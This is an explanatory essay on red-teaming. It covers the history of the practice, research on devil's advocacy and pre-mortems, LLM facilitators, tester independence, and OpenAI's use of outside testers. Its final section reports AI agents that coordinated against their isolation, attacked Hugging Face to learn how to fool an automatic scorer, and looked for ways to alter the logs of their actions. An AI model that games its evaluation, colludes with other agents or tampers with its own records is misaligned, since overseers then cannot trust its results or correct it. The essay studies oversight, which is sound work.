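*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy, so the red player's job was to defeat the Prussian plan. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union.

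Intelligence agencies, by contrast, needed red teams because their own analysts agreed with each other. Shortly before the Yom Kippur War in 1973, Israeli analysts were unanimous that Arab troop movements were no threat. Israeli intelligence afterwards set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to argue against the prevailing view. The unit is the source of the "tenth man" rule, which requires one person to disagree whenever everyone else agrees. Majumdar and colleagues warn that the version most people know, from the film *World War Z*, is partly fiction.

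After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA created a unit called Red Cell and the Pentagon set up its own red teams. The US Army began teaching officers at Fort Leavenworth to challenge the assumptions in a plan, using methods that required only pencil and paper. The school there has published its manual both as a "Red Team Handbook" and as an "Applied Critical Thinking Handbook", and the second title describes the work better.

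Computer security adopted the term in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. The work became more technical, but a thorough cybersecurity red team still attacks the organization as well as its software. Its members may persuade an employee over the phone to reveal a password, or follow someone with a badge into the building.

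In AI, the meaning of "red-teaming" narrowed. According to Majumdar and colleagues, hardly anyone in the field knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues published by the research institute Data & Society, quotes two definitions that show the change. In 2020, Miles Brundage and colleagues wrote of finding problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system". President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws "in an AI system". The second definition omits plans and organizations, though it was written only for AI red-teaming.

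Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people, observed three public red-teaming events, and found that most exercises with generative AI follow the same steps. The organizers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system and invite them to make it misbehave. Participants mostly do this by typing prompts or running a program that generates them. The organizers then analyse the results to correct the faults and to test later models.

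### One launch, two sets of questions

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, is a useful case for comparing the two kinds of red team, because OpenAI has published which checks it ran. In the week before the launch, they might have worked on these problems:

| Subject | What a model red team would try | What a plan red team would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Present bad business ideas and false beliefs, and count how often the model endorses them | Why do we treat a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer? |
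| Vulnerable users | Play someone who is losing touch with reality, over a long conversation | How would an A/B test reveal harm to one user in a thousand? |
| Gaps in testing | Look for harmful requests that get past the safeguards | Which faults do none of our tests look for? |
| The testers' unease | Find prompts that bring out whatever felt "slightly off" | Who has doubts about this launch, and have we heard them in full? |
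| Alternatives | Run the same prompts on the old and the new version | What would we lose by waiting two weeks? |
| After the launch | Repeat the prompts on the live version | What would make us withdraw the update, and who would decide? |

Although these questions are easy to write in hindsight, a plan red team could have asked which faults the tests did not cover without having thought of flattery, and an honest answer might have led the team to it.

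The right-hand column deals with several of the failings that Janis attributed to groupthink. A plan red team asks whether members are keeping doubts to themselves, whether they have stopped looking at alternatives, and whether they have planned for failure. A model red team doesn't correct these failings, because it gives the group another fact and leaves the group to interpret it.

A group that wants to launch can easily explain away what a model red team finds. Suppose a model red team makes 1,000 attempts to get a chatbot to support a dangerous delusion, and 30 succeed. The head of the product can say that the rate is only 3%, that the attackers were experts who were trying hard, and that the previous version did nearly as badly. All of this may be true. But suppose the same thing happens in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, and users have a billion conversations a week. Then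 the chatbot will support a dangerous delusion 10,000 times a week. The model red team has done its job properly whichever number the managers use, so it falls to a plan red team to ask which number should count, preferably before anyone has seen either.

NASA's engineers likewise found a reason to accept each new measurement of O-ring damage before the *Challenger* launch.

Model red-teaming can still help indirectly. If a model red team had shown that the new version of GPT-4o endorsed bad ideas twice as often as the old one, the uneasy testers could have cited that result against the A/B test, and an executive would have found it harder to treat their concern as a matter of taste.

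### Assigned and sincere disagreement

Red-teaming a plan depends on the idea that organized disagreement improves decisions. Researchers have mostly tested this idea with a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a proposal regardless of what they believe. Janis also recommended using one.

A devil's advocate seems to be better than no criticism at all. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found better judgements among individuals exposed to a devil's advocate than among those who were not. But an individual who reads a critique has no colleagues to fall out with, so this finding alone is limited evidence about groups. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk describe earlier research in which groups also did better with devil's advocacy than with an "expert-based" approach, in which nobody organizes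 any conflict over the advice. Groups did better with dialectical inquiry too, in which the critic also has to propose a rival plan.

A company could also find someone who really objects to a plan, rather than assigning someone to argue against it, and let that person speak. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent for decades, calls this authentic dissent, and her experiments compare it with assigned dissent.

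In a first study, people who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further arguments for what they already believed. But they didn't know what the advocate really thought, and this might have been the trouble. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared four situations:

- a minority who sincerely disagreed
- a devil's advocate whose own opinion the others did not know
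- a devil's advocate known to believe what he or she was assigned to argue
- a devil's advocate known to believe the opposite

They also looked at the number and quality of people's solutions, whereas the earlier study had looked only at their thoughts. The sincere minority did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

The third situation is surprising because the assignment seems to have weakened the effect even though the advocate was sincere and everybody knew it. If this holds in companies, a manager who appoints the most persistent critic of a launch as official devil's advocate may make that critic easier to ignore, because colleagues can tell themselves that she is only doing her job.

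In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about her book, Nemeth says that meeting someone who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, and that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a dissenter can free others to speak even if the dissenter is wrong. On this view, a company should not judge its critics only by how often they are right.

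The first study also points to a danger in staged criticism. If a devil's advocate leads people to collect arguments for their own side, the group may become more confident without being better informed, and it can then also claim that the plan was red-teamed.

#### Managers looking for information

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested a related question with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option before they met, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group sought information that supported the option it preferred and neglected information against it.

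Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence appears to be an important part of the reason, because people who are sure of their choice have little motive to look for evidence against it. The participants formed only 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations, so the experiment could easily have missed small differences.

In a review of their own research on groups, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) concluded that devil's advocacy makes the search for information less one-sided, though not by as much as real disagreement does.

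The two may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. Escalation of commitment fell in groups that contained real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps criticism no longer looks disloyal once someone has to criticize the plan, so the person with real objections finds it easier to speak up. The experiment bears on the sunk-cost half of NIST's claim, although a group that escalates less does not necessarily make better decisions, as the $400 million model showed.

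Douglas Yeung's suggestion that every team in an AI company should have a devil's advocate therefore looks like a second-best measure. A company would probably do better to include people who already opposed a launch in the group that decides on it, though this is hard if its critics have been resigning.

The comparison with authentic dissent can also be unfair to the devil's advocate. In the experiments, the researchers made sure that a sincere dissenter was present, which a company can't count on. If its doubters are afraid to speak, the choice is between an assigned critic and no criticism, and the older finding that a devil's advocate is better than no criticism applies.

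### The pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Everyone acts as a critic, so no single person has to play the part. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in 2007, and Collins's *The premortem* describes his procedure. The leader presents the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until every reason has been recorded. The manager then reviews the list for ways to improve the plan.

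For the GPT-4o update, the instruction could have been, "It is a week after launch, and we have had to withdraw the update. Write down why." A member of the Model Behavior team might well have written that the model flattered people.

Two details of the procedure fit research on groups. Members write before anyone speaks, so they can't adjust their answers to the leader's, and taking turns brings out facts that only one person knows. Klein describes a military project to build planning software for air campaigns. A member who had said nothing so far pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

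There is less evidence for the technique than its popularity suggests. Klein's only source was an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, published in 1989. They found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened came up with about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. They didn't check whether the extra reasons were any good. But as Collins points out, Klein wrote that the technique improves the ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30%, and this mistake has probably done a lot for the technique's reputation.

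In 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to use one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students went on to think of solutions, confidence also recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with, and the study doesn't show whether the students ended up with the right amount.

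Gallop and Bischoff (2016) ran a more convincing test, also described by Collins. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, which used either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had actually gone wrong. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the serious problems that the original project had missed. There can have been only about 20 teams, so somebody should repeat the experiment.

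*Improving Planning*, a master's thesis, reports mixed results. In the first experiment, 52 army cadets working in teams did six field exercises and used a pre-mortem in half of them. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less on their first plan, without taking longer. In the second, 72 people worked individually, and a pre-mortem produced no more reasons or solutions than asking for the worst case. In the third, with 82 people, it did produce more reasons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking people directly how a plan could fail, however the question is worded.

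A pre-mortem can also encourage people to blame things outside their control. Gandhi (2021) compared it with other exercises in three studies and a pilot, in which a total of 2,345 people thought about their own prospects in various areas of life. Those who imagined failure became less overconfident than those who imagined success, but they were also more inclined to blame outside factors such as bad luck, and no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The managers of a chatbot might likewise list hostile journalists and careless users as causes of failure, become less confident, and change nothing.

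### Language models as devil's advocates

Playing devil's advocate week after week is unpleasant, and people are often unconvincing when they argue for something they don't believe. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites both problems as reasons to give the role to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. An LLM has no career to protect, but nobody in the room thinks it believes what it is arguing, so Nemeth's results suggest it would help little.

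The largest recent trial, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had a good result. It recruited 414 people online and had them work in groups of three, 138 in all. Each group used a text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. In this hidden-profile task, like that of Stasser and Titus, each member saw six attributes of every candidate, four that the whole group saw and two that only that member saw. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate.

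A third of the groups had no help. In another third, an LLM messaged each member privately, and in the rest it messaged the whole group. The LLM was not told which candidate was best. After each new message, one LLM scored how helpful each of three interventions would be, from 0 to 100: summarizing the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. If the best score was above 70, a second LLM wrote the message.

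| Condition | Groups that chose the right candidate | Share | Unshared facts mentioned about the right candidate (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM | 15 of 46 | 32.6% | 1.7 |
| LLM writes to each member privately | 26 of 46 | 56.5% | 1.9 |
| LLM writes to the whole group | 26 of 46 | 56.5% | 2.3 |

This is a large improvement, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of it came from devil's advocacy, because nearly everyone received a summary and most also met the devil's advocate. A good summary alone could have helped people who had lost track of ten attributes for each of three candidates.

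Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with an LLM were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping groups that were already close to the right answer reach full agreement, which is a little odd because a devil's advocate is meant to encourage dissent. Even with the LLM's help, most of the unshared facts about the best candidate never came up.

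All three members of those groups had equal rank. Lee, Hwang and colleagues studied groups with unequal ranks in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). They put 96 people in 24 groups and randomly assigned three members of each to be "seniors" and one to be a "junior". In one version, an LLM regularly added its own counterarguments to the discussion, mostly as questions. This made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied. In an earlier study of such a system, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said much the same: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another junior in that study doubted whether the effort was worthwhile if the decision came out the same.

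In the other version, Lee and colleagues let the junior send objections to the LLM privately. It rephrased them and posted them as its own, mixed in with its other counterarguments so nobody could tell them apart. The researchers expected this to make the junior feel safer. Juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. One possible reason is that seniors can dismiss an objection more easily when they think a machine produced it, and the junior has to watch this happen. With only 24 groups, the result is preliminary, but it is relevant to any company that plans to collect doubts through a chatbot.

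### From the laboratory to a company

Several of the researchers avoided the common objection that participants in such experiments are students. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recruited employees and managers, Gallop and Bischoff recruited experienced engineers, and Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied rising middle managers. Even so, an afternoon in a laboratory group doesn't reproduce the conditions of a manager's job.

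Nobody in a laboratory group has spent two years on the option under attack or will lose a bonus if the group rejects it. The critic doesn't have to work with the others afterward. The group has no competitor about to launch and usually no superior who has already given the board a launch date. Participants hear the devil's advocate out because the experimenter has arranged it, whereas an executive can simply not invite the critic to the meeting.

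*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* notes that most of the tasks in research on LLMs as devil's advocates also have a right answer. Córdova's groups, for example, could have found the best candidate by counting exceptional attributes. But whether to release a chatbot depends partly on how much harm is acceptable for how much benefit. Experimenters have no right answer to that question, and a group could share every fact without settling it.

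Most of the experiments were also too short to show how repetition changes the effect of a devil's advocate. The exercise may become a ritual once everyone knows what the advocate will say. It could also become more useful if the team gets used to criticism and takes it less personally.

Laboratory experiments can show which of two methods works better when everything else is equal. One such finding is that sincere disagreement has a larger effect than assigned disagreement. I see no reason why bonuses and deadlines would reverse this result, though they could easily eliminate both effects.

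### Has AI red-teaming become too narrow?

Majumdar and colleagues think that what AI companies call red-teaming leaves out most of the original practice. In their view, its purpose was to challenge a project before anyone approved it, and testing only a finished model doesn't serve that purpose. They want red teams at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI, why the people behind the project want it, and what the system must never do. They also recommend a pre-mortem before development starts.

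Singh and colleagues make a similar complaint. They consider prompting valuable but want red teams to also examine the organization that builds the model and the society that will use it, as red teams in other fields do. Practitioners who had red-teamed in other fields often told them that calling prompting "red-teaming" overlooks what those fields have learned. Singh and colleagues add that members of the public take part only once a system exists, so they can report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers but are not asked whether teenagers should have the chatbot.

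Timing is the strongest argument for red-teaming a plan. A plan red team can work when there is only a proposal and little would be lost by stopping. By the time a model red team starts, sunk costs and the wish to finish are greatest.

The evidence that broad red-teaming would make AI systems safer is weaker. Both groups argue from the history of red-teaming and from what practitioners say, and neither compares companies that use it with companies that don't. The seven stages that Majumdar and colleagues describe cover everything from office politics to deleting old backups, and a team responsible for all of that could easily do none of it well. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the coordination would be difficult and that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI.

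Narrow tests are also useful because developers can repeat them and act on the results. Suppose a model endorses a delusion in 80 of 1,000 test conversations. The developers retrain it, run the same conversations again and find 12. They know the retraining helped, and they can run the test on every later version. An outside laboratory can also check the figure. A plan red team's objection that the company is launching too early can't be tested this way, because if the company waits, nobody will find out what would have happened had it launched.

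This argument applies better to fixed sets of tests than to people inventing attacks, since two groups of people will find different faults. Majumdar and colleagues accept that much of the testing now called red-teaming could be structured and automated, so part of the disagreement is about what "red-teaming" means. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote that some of what people called red-teaming might be better described as stress-testing or boundary-testing.

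The GPT-4o update supports both sides. In April 2025, OpenAI lacked a narrow test for flattery. With one, the testers might have stopped the launch without anyone having to criticize the company's strategy. But somebody first had to notice that the test was missing, and the people running the existing tests were unlikely to, because those tests were going well. Even with a good test, the executives would have had to decide how much flattery was too much in an update that users preferred.

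## What a challenger needs to change a decision

An organization can launch a system unchanged even after a red team finds a serious flaw. US bank regulators address this problem in their guidance on the statistical models that banks use to score loans or estimate losses. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, which describes the "effective challenge" that NIST also recommends.

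According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the people who challenge a model need the expertise to criticize it, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". At the bank with the loan model, a validator lacks expertise if she doesn't know how self-employed people report their income, independence if her bonus depends on the launch, and standing if the launch committee doesn't have to read her report.

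### Separate departments or rigorous reviews

NIST advises organizations to give testers their own reporting line, separate from the developers', but the bank regulators write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". By that standard, a knowledgeable colleague from another team could do better work than a separate department that only reruns the developers' tests.

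The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since the regulators also warn that development and validation groups may have conflicting incentives, and NIST wants challengers to have authority and stature. The practical difference is that an examiner can see from an organization chart whether validators have a separate boss, but has to read their reports to judge their rigour. A bank that doesn't want to pay for separate validators can claim that its existing reviewers are objective. The regulators say they revised the guidance partly in response to feedback from the industry, which has an interest in flexible rules, so the new wording is weak evidence that separation doesn't matter.

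The guidance also says that a bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but that an "urgent business need" can justify earlier use, with closer monitoring or limits on how the model is used. This exception would weaken a challenger at an AI company, because the company could claim an urgent business need whenever a rival was about to release a better chatbot.

SR 26-2 doesn't apply to chatbots. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. It does cover other AI models, so it would apply to the loan model. It also excludes simple arithmetic, so it wouldn't cover a bank's use of a scheme like Robodebt.

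The guidance isn't binding either. The OCC's bulletin on it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The bulletin also announces plans to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The regulators have withdrawn the 2011 guidance and the OCC's handbook on model risk, two of the five references NIST gives for separating testers from developers.

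SR 26-2 is therefore more useful to an AI company as a definition than as a rule. Its definition includes changing the model because of the review, a step that NIST's item 2.1 does not specify.

### When better testing hardly helps

Suppose a red team is about to test a chatbot that has a serious flaw. The team changes the launch decision only if it finds the flaw, its report reaches the person who decides, and that person acts on it. Say the team has a 90% chance of finding the flaw, a report of the flaw has an 80% chance of reaching the decider, and the decider has a 50% chance of acting on a report that arrives. Multiplying these gives 36%, so even a team that is very likely to find the flaw has only about a one-in-three chance of changing the decision.

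| Change | Finds the flaw | Report reaches the decider | Decider acts | Decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Better testing | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A direct line to the decider | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| More standing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Better testing eliminates nine out of ten missed flaws here, but it raises the chance of a changed decision by only four percentage points. Even perfect tests couldn't raise that chance above 40%, because the report would still get lost or ignored as often as before. Giving the challenger more standing raises the chance by 29 points.

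These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour better testing. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so its chance of clearly identifying the problem may have been closer to 0.2. With the other two numbers unchanged, the chance of a changed decision falls to 0.08. More standing would raise it only to 0.14, while a test that finds the flaw nine times in ten would raise it to 0.36. A company should work on whichever step fails most often, which it can identify by reviewing old warnings. At DHS, the pilot results apparently never reached the secretary in writing, so a better pilot would not have helped.

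The three steps also affect each other. A clear result is harder to dismiss than a vague one, so better testing can make the decider more likely to act. More standing can make flaws harder to find, because developers may hide things from a red team that can block their launch, much as the lending officers resisted downgrading borrowers. If developers' secrecy cut the chance of finding the flaw from 0.9 to 0.6, the red team with more standing would have a 0.43 chance of changing the decision, still better than the 0.36 without it. If the chance of finding the flaw fell below 0.5, the added standing would make the red team less likely to change the decision.

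A red team can also change a decision for the worse. Suppose that 20 of 100 launches have a serious flaw and that the red team wrongly reports such a flaw in 8 of the other 80. With the original numbers, the company stops about 7 flawed launches and 3 sound ones. If the red team has more standing, the company stops about 13 flawed launches and 6 sound ones, which is probably a good trade if the flaws are dangerous. But if a careless red team with the same standing wrongly reported flaws in half of the sound launches, the company would stop about 29 of them. This is a good reason for the regulators to require both expertise and standing. It may also be why executives are reluctant to give a veto to testers whose record they don't know.

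### Five parts of independence

People often describe a tester as independent because of one fact, for instance that she works for another company. But a tester can depend on the developer in at least five ways:

- **Pay.** The developer may pay her, or she may hope for more work from it.
- **Reporting line.** Her boss may be someone who wants the launch to go ahead.
- **Choice of questions.** The developer may decide what she is allowed to examine.
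- **Access.** She may see only the versions, documents and people that the developer shows her.
- **Freedom to publish.** The developer may be able to delay, edit or suppress her report.

The table compares the usual positions of an internal red team, an outside contractor, and a public institute (a government body that tests AI models). Actual positions vary with contracts and legal powers.

| | Internal red team | Contracted outsider | Public institute |
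|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Salary, and often shares, from the developer | A fee from the developer, and perhaps later contracts | Public money |
| Reporting line | An executive of the developer | Its own managers, who want to keep the client | A minister or the head of an agency |
| Choice of questions | Managers set the priorities, but staff can notice other problems | The contract sets them | The institute chooses, within its remit and what the developer agrees to |
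| Access | The deepest and longest | Whatever the contract allows, often briefly | Whatever the developer grants, unless a law compels more |
| Freedom to publish | Very little | Whatever the contract allows | More, but it may have signed confidentiality terms |

None of the three is independent in every respect. The internal team is the weakest on pay and publication, but it has the best access because the company controls it. Companies show outsiders less because they worry about leaks. The public institute is stronger on pay and publication but has less access. It may have to rely on the organization it examines for its facts, as Australia's Ombudsman did in the Robodebt case, unless it can compel evidence as the Royal Commission could.

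A contracted tester may be a separate company and still depend on the developer, as Thiokol depended on NASA. A fee doesn't always make a tester dishonest. Companies pay their own auditors, who sometimes refuse to approve the accounts. The danger is greater when the tester also earns money from the developer in other ways. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that outsiders who work inside AI companies as evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with those companies.

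Because challengers with more access tend to have less freedom, a company could divide the work. Its internal team would look for flaws, and an outsider with less access to the system would check whether managers had answered the team's findings. The outsider would need to see the list of findings and what happened to each one, but wouldn't need to understand every test.

### Red teams that weren't supposed to win

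*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people who red-teamed generative AI in China, or worked closely with those who did, about what happened to their findings. Ren and colleagues recruited them through social networks and participants' referrals. They used the first two interviews to improve the questions. The other 15 interviews averaged 46 minutes and included people from technology companies, universities, government projects and firms that test other companies' systems. Two researchers separately labelled passages in the first transcripts, compared their labels, and gradually grouped them into themes.

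The interviewees described three kinds of obstacle, the most direct of which Ren and colleagues call resistance. Red-teaming usually began after the software was finished, and sometimes just before release, so a serious finding meant expensive changes. One tester from an outside firm recalled that on the fifth day his boss hinted that the red team should let the system's defenders (the "blue team") win.

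Another tester's team found it could get into a weather prediction system, plant fabricated disaster warnings and pause the sensors. At first, managers liked the fake warnings and thought of using them to promote the product. Once they realized that the flaw was in the system's basic design and that the defenders, or blue team, couldn't fix it, they ordered the testers to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. His team had found the flaw and told the people in charge, but it couldn't get them to act, and they became less receptive as they learned how serious the flaw was.

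Ren and colleagues call the second obstacle "mediocracy", meaning doing only the minimum that regulators demand. One social media company had its testers check whether a chatbot used words from a fixed list, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety, since regulators would be unlikely to single it out. These red teams may do everything their managers ask and still have almost no chance of finding a new kind of harm.

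The third obstacle, inertia, comes from familiarity. A university researcher said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers expect them. This supports NIST's advice to separate red-teamers from developers. But red-teamers who know nothing about the training may waste days on attacks that could never work.

Red teams often had very low standing from the start. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern probably could not persuade a product director to miss a launch date, however good the evidence. One man raised his team's standing by being useful. He suggested using ChatGPT to produce many versions of a piece of false information for a test, his colleagues adopted the method, and the red team began to lead the exercises.

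The study can't show how common any of this is. It is small, recruiting through acquaintances tends to find people with similar experiences, and China's rules on content probably make word lists more important there than elsewhere. More than half of the participants had been red-teaming for less than a year, which may partly explain why the study found junior red teams. Managers might also describe some of these events differently. The weather company's leaders may have had a good reason to stop a test that was interfering with sensors, though that wouldn't explain why they wanted the defenders to win.

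Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming earlier, before sunk costs grow, and using research on real users to choose what to test. An early start also gives the red team time to repeat a test that managers dispute.

### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the company's own account of the process in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. One stated purpose is independent assessment, which they expect to reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

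OpenAI chooses the outside testers, decides which version of the model they will use, and gives them instructions and a format for their findings. Its internal teams usually set the first priorities because they know the model best, and the testers then narrow or widen them. In some campaigns, testers can explore whatever they like. Afterwards, OpenAI turns the findings into repeatable tests for later models. The testers bring expertise that the company may lack, such as in medicine or regional politics. They have little control over the questions or their access to the model, and none of these steps gives them a say in the launch.

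Testers' findings do lead to changes. Testers found prompts that got past the safeguards against sexual images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and the company strengthened the safeguards before release. Others noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the voice of the person speaking to it, and OpenAI built protections and new tests for this. But OpenAI could fix both faults and still launch the products. We can't tell from these examples what would have happened if the only remedy had been to wait six months.

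OpenAI also decides what counts as a fault. After a red-teaming campaign, its staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model violated it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave. Someone has to make these judgments, because outsiders disagree with each other and will call some harmless answers dangerous. But outsiders are most valuable when they notice something nobody at the company had thought of, and in those cases they have no policy to support them.

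The timing of access also involves a trade-off. Testers who get a model before OpenAI has added safeguards can see what it is capable of, but their findings may be out of date by the launch. If they wait for the finished product, they see what users see, but only after its release. Access is probably most useful for the launch decision between these two points, when most safeguards are in place and the company can still delay. Testers also need enough time with the model, because in three days they will mostly miss flaws that take longer to find.

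OpenAI publishes some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, and chooses which examples to include. Some of the secrecy protects the public rather than the company, since publishing a method for getting past safeguards could help people misuse the model. Ahmad and colleagues also mention that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their research or business. They treat this as a question of fairness, but it also affects independence, because testers who benefit have a reason not to annoy the company that provides the access.

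Critics want outsiders to have more power and protection. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Deb Raji, who has audited AI systems, said that auditors have no protection against retaliation and that the companies they audit face few consequences. Many speakers wanted legal "safe harbors" to protect people who test AI systems in good faith from being sued. A safe harbor would let outsiders test a released product without the company's permission, but it wouldn't give them access before launch.

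Ahmad and colleagues partly agree with their critics. They conclude that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". That means someone outside the company should decide how bad a result has to be before the company must respond. Such a threshold would make a bad result harder to explain away, as would a withdrawal criterion set before launch.

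### Investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents attacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results and is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

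METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

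OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI proposed the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question is sensible, but the answer could shift some blame to the test's designers. The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned remedies would work. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had described related activity before and after that week.

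OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general terms of the engagement. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They admit in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Even an unpaid outsider can therefore depend on the company it investigates.

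#### What the outsiders added

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Press reports had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test by finding the answers. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents from trying to deceive the scorer. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions.

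OpenAI published its own report on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two. OpenAI's report covers the whole period and reveals that the company didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". According to Forlini, the report leaves out the exact instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

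The admission about early signals leaves open what happened to them, which is the question that matters most for deciding between groupthink and rival explanations. Somebody may have seen a signal and kept quiet, or reported it to a person who thought it was normal, or the signals may have sat in a log that nobody read. The outsiders had no mandate to find out which. They investigated the agents' reasoning in great detail, but not that of the people who were supposed to be watching. They also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't confirm its account.

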